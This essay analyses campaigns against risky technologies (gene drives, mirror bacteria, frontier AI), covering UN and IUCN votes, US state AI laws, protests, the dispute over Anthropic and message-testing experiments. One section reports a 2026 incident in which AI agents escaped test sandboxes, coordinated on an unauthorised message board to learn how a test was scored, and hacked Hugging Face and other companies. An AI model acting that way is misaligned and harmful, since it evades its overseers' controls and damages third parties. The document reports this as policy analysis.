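An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to about half its offspring. A gene drive copies itself from one chromosome to the other, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. It can therefore spread through a population even if it harms the animals that carry it. Researchers hope to use drives to reduce the number of mosquitoes that transmit malaria, which kills around 600,000 people a year, most of them African children. Conservationists have considered using drives against rats on islands.

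NGOs took the issue of gene drives to the UN Convention on Biological Diversity, where they had already worked on synthetic organisms. IPS's *U.N. Body Urges Caution on Synthetic Bacteria, Geoengineering* (2010) quotes a campaigner from the ETC Group, a Canada-based NGO, as saying that "we have a de facto moratorium" on releasing such organisms, but she was referring to a recommendation whose wording governments still disputed. In December 2016, at the convention's conference in Cancún, more than 160 organisations asked governments for a moratorium on gene drives, but governments only urged caution.

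The campaigners tried again at Sharm El-Sheikh in November 2018. The Genetic Literacy Project reports that dozens of scientists opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so a few governments friendly to biotechnology were enough to defeat the proposal. Several African governments also opposed it because they hoped to use the mosquitoes. Both sides accepted a compromise that governments should consider releases only after assessing the risks case by case and, where appropriate, seeking the consent of affected communities.

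The campaigners had a serious argument that a drive released in one country could cross into another that had not agreed to it, and that nobody knew how to recall one. Some insiders shared the concern, including Kevin Esvelt, the biologist who had proposed building drives with CRISPR in 2014. He warned in 2017 that self-spreading drives could behave like invasive species, and argued for versions that would die out. But neither side had field evidence, because nobody had released a gene drive outdoors. If the tool worked, any delay caused by a moratorium would have harmed African families but not European NGOs.

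### One vote short in Abu Dhabi

In October 2025 the campaign moved to the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose roughly 1,500 members include governments, NGOs and Indigenous peoples' organisations. They decide by majority, so no single government could block a motion. Motion 133 called for a moratorium on genetically engineering any wild species in natural ecosystems. GMWatch's *No "undo button" for nature* (2025), a press release on a website critical of genetic engineering, reported that over 90 NGOs supported it, and Grist reported lobbying by Indigenous-led groups and by beekeeping and farming organisations. The phrase "undo button" put the strongest objection, irreversibility, in plain terms.

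The 2018 compromise now hampered the campaign. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–15 October 2025* (2025), the Australian foundation Minderoo argued that the motion contradicted the convention's decision. Groups from Germany, Benin, Canada and Switzerland disputed this at length. Members narrowly voted to end the debate, accepted five amendments, and then narrowly rejected the amended motion. GMWatch's *IUCN votes on gene editing in conservation* (2025) reports that the margin was a single vote.

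Members also adopted a policy on synthetic biology that calls for case-by-case decisions. Revive & Restore (2025), an organisation that promotes genetic tools for conservation, put the majority at 88%. The campaigners had lost the support of the large conservation groups, which act as gatekeepers on this subject. Of the 19 British members that voted on the policy, 17 supported it, including the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds and WWF's British branch. In the GM crops campaign, by contrast, Greenpeace had sided with the campaigners. The campaigners' motion may have failed because it was so broad. It covered self-spreading drives but also work that some conservationists wanted, such as restoring lost genetic diversity to endangered animals.

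An IUCN moratorium would have had no legal force, as the campaigners acknowledged, but governments might have cited it when they refused permits.

### Why Burkina Faso stopped a mosquito project

The campaigners' clearest success came two months earlier in Burkina Faso, where a single government stopped Target Malaria's work there. The research group, led from Imperial College London and funded largely by the Gates Foundation, had worked in the country since 2012. In 2019 it released several thousand sterile male mosquitoes, the first release of genetically modified mosquitoes in Africa. On 11 August 2025 it released a second strain, engineered to produce mostly male offspring. Neither strain carried a gene drive. Within two weeks the military government ordered the project to stop all its activities and had its mosquitoes destroyed.

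A coalition of Burkinabè groups had opposed the project for years, arguing that it was dangerous and that foreigners were experimenting on Africans. The government published no evidence that the mosquitoes had hurt anyone. It had also been tightening its control over foreign-funded organisations, so it is hard to tell how much the campaign contributed. Foreign donors were paying for the project, so the decision cost the government little. Any harm from the decision would fall on people who catch malaria, which killed about 16,000 people in the country in 2023. Target Malaria lost its most advanced field site, but the research continued with partners in other African countries.

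One military government did what the convention's members had twice declined to do when it closed a project within days, without giving evidence. Campaigners who welcome the result have reason to be uneasy about the method, because such a government could close an NGO the same way.

### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Living things build proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium, made entirely from the opposite forms, would work internally much like an ordinary one. But enzymes and immune cells recognise molecules by shape, so they might fail to digest or detect it. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it either. If it could live on nutrients that have no handedness, it might spread through people, animals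 and soil with little to stop it.

In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and 35 co-authors warned in *Science* that nobody should build a mirror organism unless compelling evidence showed it would be safe (*Confronting risks of mirror life*). They published a technical report of about 300 pages alongside the paper. Two of them noted in Think Global Health that some of the group had spent years working towards the technology. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota gave up her own attempt to build a mirror cell.

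The evidence that mirror life would be dangerous was indirect. Chemists had shown that mirror proteins resist digestion, and the rest was inference from how immune systems and microbes work. Nobody can test the main claim without building a mirror organism. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, still puts mirror life ten to thirty years away.

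Scientists discussed the warning in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium. *Mirror Life*, a short brief from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, called for agreed "red lines" and a global forum. The strongest measure so far is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, which bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Institutions that break the rules can lose their grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years.

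The policy mentions mirror organisms only in footnotes and exempts purely computational work. Universities that take federal money must report dangerous research funded by others, but the government only encourages companies without federal money to follow the rules, and admits that it needs new legislation to go further. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American microbiologists' society objecting that the policy's broad categories would impede work on infectious diseases. By September 2026 no government had banned mirror-life research by law, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute.

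GMWatch quotes a physician who called the mirror life warning "virtue signalling", and a second critic who thought that warning about a hypothetical danger decades away let scientists avoid arguing about risky virus research today. Another critic, the biologist Stuart Newman, thinks the danger is closer. He expects mirror organisms within about five years, and says that ordinary bacteria carrying mirror gene circuits are already within reach.

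The harder disagreement is over where research should stop. Almost nobody wants to ban mirror molecules, which the body breaks down slowly and which could make longer-lasting medicines. But scientists will learn to build a mirror cell partly by making its components. They have already made enzymes that copy mirror DNA, and they might next make a mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins. That would make mirror drugs much cheaper to produce, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to a living mirror cell. Ireland's *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) reports wide agreement that nobody should create the organism, but finds that preventing it is harder than it sounds.

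### Was the forecast enough?

Leading researchers gave up their goal of creating mirror life because of forecast harm, before there had been any accident or victims. Forecast harm can therefore lead researchers to restrain their own work. Their warning is also more credible than one from a rival or an opponent because they had pursued the goal themselves.

It is less clear that the forecast alone moved the American government. Its policy carries out a May 2025 executive order on gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous. Political demand for that order came from the argument over whether Covid-19 had escaped from a laboratory, and officials added mirror organisms to a list they were already writing. The campaign against blinding lasers had similarly benefited from a conference called to deal with landmines. Without the pandemic, the only restraints on mirror life might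 still be the scientists' promise and some UN recommendations.

Restraint also required little sacrifice. The researchers could keep working on mirror molecules, and no company had a mirror organism to sell. A better explanation than the lack of profit is that restraint comes easily when the people giving something up can get most of its benefits another way. Couples could use testing instead of embryo editing, and scientists working on recombinant DNA could resume nearly all their experiments under new precautions. Profit was also absent from gene drives, where charities and governments paid for most of the research. The proposed moratorium still failed, because malaria researchers and several African governments wanted what the technology promised, whereas no comparable group needs a mirror bacterium.

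The mirror-life agreement will be tested if a company builds a mirror ribosome and starts making drugs with it. The forbidden step, creating a mirror organism, will then be shorter, and people with money at stake will argue over where it begins. AI researchers have also published open letters of warning, but most signed after companies in their field already had money at stake.

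## What campaigns on frontier AI risk have done from 2023 to 2026

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable AI model on the market, the Future of Life Institute called for a pause. It had to ask companies to stop, whereas the biologists who paused recombinant DNA research in 1974 were asking colleagues. Campaigners have since taken up different methods. The institute and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, collect signatures from famous people. ControlAI and Encode lobby legislators, and PauseAI and StopAI protest in the street. Since 2025 campaigners and AI companies have also put money into American elections.

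### Open letters

The March 2023 letter called for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, signed it, as did Elon Musk and more than 30,000 others. No company paused. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the letter lacked technical nuance, but also that his company was not training GPT-5 at the time. Musk announced his own AI company in July. In September, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, said executives had told him privately that they wanted to slow down but felt trapped in a race.

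In May 2023 CAIS published a softer text, a single sentence that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It committed signatories to nothing, and company heads could sign it, as Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025), part of its grading of AI companies, lists four signatories from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models: chief executive Dario Amodei, president Daniela Amodei, and co-founders Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah.

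Governments responded that year. Britain announced an AI safety summit in June and held it in November at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States set up institutes to test models. President Biden ordered companies to report their largest training runs, an order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The extinction statement probably helped, because it made it respectable for ministers to discuss the subject, but ChatGPT had already put AI on governments' agendas.

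Campaigners asked for more in 2025. In September more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", uses and behaviours of AI that nobody should permit. Their examples included AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without permission. With less than a month left, governments have not agreed on a list. In October the Future of Life Institute published a call for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories were a much more varied group than in 2023. They included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, as well as Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, President Obama's former security adviser Susan Rice, Prince Harry and more than 100,000 others. The heads of the leading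 AI companies did not sign, and no government has adopted the ban.

Company leaders had therefore signed the text that called for no action from them and avoided the ones that did. That has begun to change. By late July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including 533 at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI, had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement on the speed of AI development. They included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. These signatories still work for the companies, so they risk more by speaking out than the retired generals who opposed landmines, who no longer had careers to protect. But they also have an interest in what kind of slowdown governments choose.

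### Lobbying for laws

Lobbyists have achieved more than letter-writers, though their gains are modest. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to let the makers of general-purpose models regulate themselves under the EU's AI Act, as the French developer Mistral had urged. The Future of Life Institute and others lobbied against this. The final law requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Volunteers now lobby over the details. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes supporters meeting their own members of the European Parliament, and a hope of working with Brando Benifei, one of the law's main negotiators, to extend the law's code of practice to models that companies use only internally.

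ControlAI, which Andrea Miotti founded in London, briefs legislators one at a time and asks them to endorse a short public statement. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. The Labour Party had promised such rules before the 2024 election but had not yet introduced them. The norm entrepreneurs Finnemore and Sikkink describe worked the same way, but a backbencher's signature is much easier to get than a government's.

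The main fights took place in American states. In February 2024 the Californian senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. CAIS's lobbying arm and Encode, which began as a student organisation, sponsored the bill. It would have required developers to test whether their models could cause mass casualties or huge damage, and to keep the ability to shut them down. Developers who neglected these duties could have been taken to court if disaster followed. Hinton, Bengio, Musk and more than a hundred employees of AI companies supported the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

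California's legislature passed the bill by large majorities. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that it regulated models by their size and ignored how people used them. Relying on size was a weakness, since a small model can be dangerous, but a general-purpose model has too many uses to regulate each one separately. Newsom appointed experts to advise him. Wiener drew on their report for a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto.

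New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. After technology companies lobbied, Governor Kathy Hochul made lawmakers agree to bring it close to California's law before she signed it in December. Lawmakers gave up a clause that would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
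| Main target | models costing over $100 million to train | developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety plan | write it, follow it, hire an outside auditor | publish it and follow it | publish it and follow it |
| Shutdown | developers must be able to switch models off | no rule | no rule |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours |
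| Top penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

A fine of $1 million is small for a company that earns billions, and both laws let each company write its own safety plan. But once a company has published its plan, it can be fined for breaking it, and campaigners can hold the company to what it said, as British campaigners did with ministers over cluster munitions. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's will take effect in January 2027.

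The companies' allies then tried to stop the states from regulating AI at all. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. Child-safety groups, state attorneys general and conservatives such as Bannon joined the AI campaigners in opposing it, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December Trump directed the Justice Department by executive order to challenge state AI laws in court.

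### Subpoenas and election money

OpenAI also went after campaigners through the courts. In 2025, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Musk, it subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode and the Midas Project, a small watchdog, to find out whether Musk was funding them. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, said that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home during dinner, and that OpenAI had also demanded his private messages about SB 53. OpenAI said it had reason to ask who was behind its critics. Encode said Musk had not funded it.

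The companies' side has spent most on elections. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that launched in August 2025 and reported raising $125 million that year. Meta put another $65 million into its own funds, mainly for state races. In November, Leading the Future named its first target, Alex Bores, the assemblyman behind the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress. Its adverts mostly attacked him over his former job at the data company Palantir rather than his AI bill, which suggests that its strategists did not expect voters to punish a candidate for regulating AI.

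Two former members of Congress, one from each party, set up Public First to support candidates who favour AI safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic gave it $20 million. Campaigners who wanted to match the industry's spending thus depended on money from a frontier developer.

### On the street

PauseAI, which the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, wants an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful models. Its first protests were tiny. Westminster Extra's *Warning… ‘governments are racing ahead’ with AI* describes two British members setting up a table outside Google DeepMind's headquarters in London and handing out academic papers and chocolate brownies. A protest in summer 2025 drew a few dozen people.

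On 28 February 2026 about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. Pull the Plug, which co-organised the protest, counted 500 over the whole day. A film-industry editor and a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion had started Pull the Plug a few months before. PauseAI called the protest the largest yet about AI safety. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* noted that London has seen far bigger marches for other causes.

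The two groups had different demands. PauseAI (2026) asked company chiefs to publicly support a pause, as a first step towards binding international rules. Pull the Plug wanted citizens' assemblies with legal power over how AI develops. Marchers told Transformer about stolen artwork, jobs, and data centres' water use. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon that week over military uses of its models had filled the technology press, but the people Transformer asked had not followed it. So the march had reached well beyond those who read about AI policy.

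Some of PauseAI's supporters find this breadth uncomfortable. A chant about "techbros" set off a long argument in the British group's online chat. Critics inside the movement fear that people who don't understand the danger will demand the wrong things, as they think environmentalists did when they fought nuclear power and GM crops. Defenders reply that a pause would address most of the coalition's complaints at once, so its members need not agree on why they want one. That reasoning works better for a slogan than for a negotiation, because an illustrator would gain little from a treaty that froze the largest models and left today's image generators alone.

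Organisers of a march planned for San Francisco on 21 March made the demand easier to accept. According to Intelligibberish's *Anti-AI Protest Movement Grows*, they wanted each company chief to promise to stop if all the others did, with independent auditors checking. Hassabis had already said he would support a pause if there were international collaboration. A company that makes a conditional promise does not have to act until its rivals make the same one. This makes the promise attractive but also weak, because each company can blame the others when nothing happens. The promise also does not bind Chinese developers.

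StopAI, a smaller group in the San Francisco area, wants a permanent ban and uses civil disobedience. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices and been taken to court for it. In September 2025 one of them, Guido Reichstadter, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office for about a month while others fasted outside DeepMind in London, but neither company changed its plans.

### Threats and violence

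In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices because of a threat. StopAI said that one of its co-founders had assaulted another member, and that his remarks had made the group fear he would get a weapon and attack AI company employees. The group expelled him and alerted the police and the companies.

In April 2026 a man threw a firebomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old outside OpenAI's headquarters, which he had allegedly threatened to burn down. Nobody was hurt. PauseAI found that the suspect had joined its public chat server, said he had held no role in the organisation, and condemned the attack.

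Critics said that people who hear that a company is about to kill everyone will eventually turn to violence. Campaigners replied that this does not follow, because an attack on one executive would not stop his company, let alone its competitors, and would make a treaty harder to win. Their argument is sound, but it assumes that every frightened listener thinks through the consequences, and no organisation can vet everyone who joins an open chat server. StopAI reported its own co-founder, which is better evidence of good faith than any statement.

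### After the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Agents are models that carry out long tasks on their own. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. *AISN #79*, an issue of CAIS's newsletter, reported that Anthropic's agents had also got out of supposedly secure environments and hacked companies (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

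Campaigners had warned for years that models might deceive their developers and evade controls, and opponents had called this science fiction. The logs from this incident documented a case of it. But the incident caused no deaths and its direct victim was another technology company, so it was a much milder shock than mad cow disease.

Congress reacted first, when Representative Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Dario Amodei on 10 August about the incidents involving Anthropic's models. Casar (2026) complained on 2 September that the company's answer left out the logs and did not fully answer most of his questions. The White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but kept the text secret.

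The public reacted more when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 9 September, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes public attention surging over the following days and growing further when the heads of frontier companies called for a slowdown. In an essay that month, Amodei argued that companies must pace the development of frontier models. The British politician Darren Jones called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence. In a letter quoted in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, he allowed that the warnings might be "marketing hype" before companies sold shares, but said that governments had to step in either way.

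Companies then gave outsiders more access. In October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to its own employees', and in November OpenAI reached agreements with METR and three other assessors. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

It is hard to say how much of this the break-in caused, because models were improving quickly and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, which would have brought scrutiny anyway. The break-in seems to have mattered most to officials, who could demand documents about a specific event. Everyone else stayed interested only when someone gave up a well-paid job.

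### Three bills in Congress

No federal law has followed. In December 2026 Transformer described three proposals as the strongest AI bills yet. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create an evaluation system and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so campaigners had at least kept what they won in California and New York after the fights of 2025.

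Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, the kind of rule that let European governments hold up GM crops. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, has one Republican backer. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

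The SAFE AI draft comes closest to what the signers of the 2023 letter wanted. It includes a power to limit growth in AI capabilities, which would have been unthinkable in Washington when they signed. But the signers wanted a pause, and a government could leave this power unused. The proposal is also still a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, a long way from becoming law.

### Allies or targets?

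Campaigners have disagreed most bitterly over Anthropic. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, saying they would take safety more seriously. Its leaders signed the extinction statement, and it endorsed California's SB 53 when most of its rivals did not. Trump's advisers accused it of scaring people to win rules that would hold back smaller competitors. Amodei replied publicly in October 2025, defending the company's record and its support for SB 53, which exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

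Such a company is useful to people who lobby legislators. It can tell a senator that a rule is workable when its competitors say it isn't. It also has money, and employees who know what the models can do.

Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, thinks this is the problem. In *Anthropic delenda est* (roughly, "Anthropic must be destroyed"), she responds to people who ask why she attacks Anthropic when other AI companies are worse. She says Anthropic does the same harm as the others by trying to build superintelligence, and further harm by spreading the idea that somebody can build it safely. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older organisation that wants development to stop, argues from the company's own premises. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted as So8res (2026), he says he doesn't know whether it is moral to build a lethal technology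 because others would do it less carefully. But he is sure that anyone who does so must do everything possible to change the circumstances that force the choice, and he thinks Anthropic has not.

Two events in 2026 strengthened their side. In February Anthropic dropped the promise in its safety policy to pause on its own if it could not make a model safe enough. Kaplan, its chief scientist, said that stopping alone would help nobody if competitors carried on. In July Tegmark said in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that companies that once broadly refused military work, including Anthropic, had changed their minds too.

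In October the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shown to a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal lobbying, said the draft put ideas the company had published months earlier into legislative language. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged it stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law (*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026). He also objected that Anthropic could not excuse the draft as incomplete, because a company circulates a bill to show what it wants (*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026).

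CAIS, which had collected the Anthropic founders' signatures in 2023, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control, of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and of quietly weakening its pledges. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories include the leaders of ControlAI, PauseAI, the Future of Life Institute and Soares's institute, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and Guillaume Verdon, founder of a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, CAIS also accuses Anthropic of pitching self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage and of lobbying to weaken safety bills.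 More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*.

To hold together such a broad coalition, the statement had to be ambiguous and avoid asking for any law. It condemns "self-serving regulation", which a safety campaigner can read as rules too weak to bind Anthropic and an accelerationist can read as rules meant to crush Anthropic's competitors. Norway's 2007 declaration on cluster munitions was just as ambiguous, but it committed the signatories to keep negotiating until they had settled what the words meant. The November statement contains no such commitment.

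Anthropic was also the easiest company to shame, because it had made promises and seems to care what safety researchers think of it. A developer that has promised less, such as Musk's, is harder to accuse of breaking its word. Campaigners who concentrate on Anthropic may therefore lead other companies to promise nothing. But if they spare it, it can break its safety pledges without consequence.

Amodei spoke at the stock exchange the day after the statement appeared. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) presents his remarks as an answer to people who doubted that a listed company would put safety first, and does not mention the statement. He said Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control, and that "we will not bend to either business nor political pressure". He defended the company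 more generally in the September essay, arguing that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless, so the company was seeking a middle way.

Anthropic's structure gives that promise some support. A trust with a duty to the company's mission can appoint four of its seven directors. But the seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders can together dissolve the trust, and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees might do so in a fight over whether to delay a model. Employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, so a long delay would hurt the people who have to decide on it. Investors bought $81.3 billion of shares in the largest stock market launch on record, but this is poor evidence that the statement failed, because the sale was almost complete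 when CAIS published it.

### Votes against data centres

The people who have done most to obstruct the AI industry are mostly not worried about extinction. On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models, in nearly every local ballot measure about them. Political Wire, citing CNBC, counted 41 measures to restrict construction, across ten states. Capital B reported that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water and air pollution.

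AI campaigners have begun to work with this movement. Groups across Britain protested at data centres on the weekend of the London march. Global Action Plan coordinated several of these protests and supported the march. Senator Bernie Sanders, who has called for a national moratorium on new data centres since December 2025, cites the dangers of the technology as well as its costs to workers and households.

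Local opponents of data centres and campaigners on frontier AI risk share only some concerns. When a town refuses a data centre, the company can build it in another town or abroad, and a company that paid residents' electricity bills and cooled its computers without local water would answer most of their objections. Someone who fears superintelligence would object just as much to a clean and quiet data centre. Still, frontier models need enormous amounts of computing power, so delays in building would slow AI development a little, whatever the opponents' motives. Some opposition to data centres has been violent. In April 2026 somebody fired at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note against data centres.

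### What the public thinks

American polls show widespread unease about AI. In a Pew survey from June 2025, half of adults said they were more concerned than excited about its growing use, up from 37% in 2021, and 10% were more excited than concerned. Gallup found the same year that 80% wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. In an NBC News poll from March 2026, 26% viewed AI positively and 46% negatively. A Future of Life Institute survey, published with its superintelligence statement, found that 64% wanted superhuman AI to be developed only once proven safe, or never. The institute campaigns on the issue and wrote the questions, but the result is consistent with the independent polls. All four surveys predate the break-in at Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation.

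Many more people are concerned about AI than consider it the most important issue. Gallup asks Americans every month to name the country's most important problem, and in 2025 no more than about 1% mentioned technology of any kind. Most people who worry about AI are also thinking of more immediate problems than extinction, such as jobs, fraud and false information. A candidate could therefore ignore AI at little political risk, whatever majorities told pollsters. The data-centre votes turned out differently partly because data centres were the only issue on the ballot.

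## What experiments show about extinction warnings and disruptive protest

Campaigners on frontier AI disagree about whether to lead with human extinction, and about whether protests that break the law help or hurt them. The history of a campaign can't answer either question, because nobody can rerun it with another slogan or without its most disruptive members. Experimenters instead assign people at random to different messages, so any difference between the groups comes from the message or from chance. Campaigners need to know what people will do next year, but these experiments mostly measure what people say a few minutes after seeing the message.

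### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

Critics who work on bias and misinformation have long complained that talk of extinction distracts from harms people already suffer. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim on 10,800 people in three rounds between February and June 2024. All were American except 1,500 Britons in the second round. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. Other groups read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing.

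The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed people's average ratings. A dash means that the article gives no figure for that round.

| What people rated | Scale | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| How serious present harms would be | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |
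| How likely present harms are | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with so many tests a few would look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only the two figures for catastrophe and the +0.18 for present harms remained statistically significant. The fall of 0.42 points, the one result that supports the critics, narrowly missed the threshold and did not recur in the larger third round. Participants in that round also rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe, whatever they had read.

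This is good evidence that extinction stories do not make readers care less about bias or job losses. But the critics were also worried about ministers, funders and journalists. Unlike a reader, who can worry more about several risks at once, a parliamentary committee with time for one hearing has to choose a subject. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, also notes that the experiments do not show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

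The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that wants more public debate about extinction, has tested whether media coverage makes people think of AI as an extinction risk. Its researchers ask people to list the three events most likely to wipe out humanity within a century, show them an article or video, and ask again. They count a person as aware if the list includes AI, robots or computers. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public* (Georgiadis, 2023) reported the first test. In later tests, researchers compared articles with videos and asked about a moratorium.

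The open question usefully avoids prompting people to think of AI. But anyone who has just watched a video about AI and extinction will probably mention AI, so the second answer partly measures attention. The observatory's repeated surveys of Americans are more informative. The share who mentioned AI unprompted rose from about 7% in December 2022 to about 12% the following spring, when ChatGPT and the first open letter were in the news.

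### Extinction against jobs, children and the environment

Newer tests have compared extinction with other reasons to act. For the Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion on AI, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, and reported the results in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time, 15 times each, and asked which would make them most and least likely to do something, such as sign a petition. Jobs came first overall. Messages about children also scored highly, and their scores varied less from one message to the next. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, mental health and inequality did worse, and extinction came last. Even among people aged 18 to 24, extinction ranked only fourth.

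In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology entrepreneur on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports the results. Participants read about a harm from AI, and the researchers then measured how willing they were to act. On an index with a maximum of 100, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation during the trial.

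Extinction came last in both tests, though they used different methods in different countries. The results differ more on what should replace it. The Seismic Foundation didn't include environmental damage among its themes, so its test can't show whether jobs would have beaten it. Jobs may also be a weaker theme than the American ranking suggests. In the foundation's focus groups, people cared a lot about their jobs but tended to think it was up to them to retrain. People angry about a data centre, by contrast, can go to a planning meeting.

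The effect of appeals to fairness is harder to judge. *Go mobilize lessons from GM protests for pausing AI*, an essay that draws on the fight over GM crops, advises AI protesters to emphasise injustice because reasoned arguments about risk do not mobilise people. The American test gives this advice little support, since messages about inequality did well mainly with people aged 25 to 34. But those messages were not necessarily about companies imposing a danger on everyone else, which is closer to what angered opponents of GM food, and corporate power was not one of the six themes tested.

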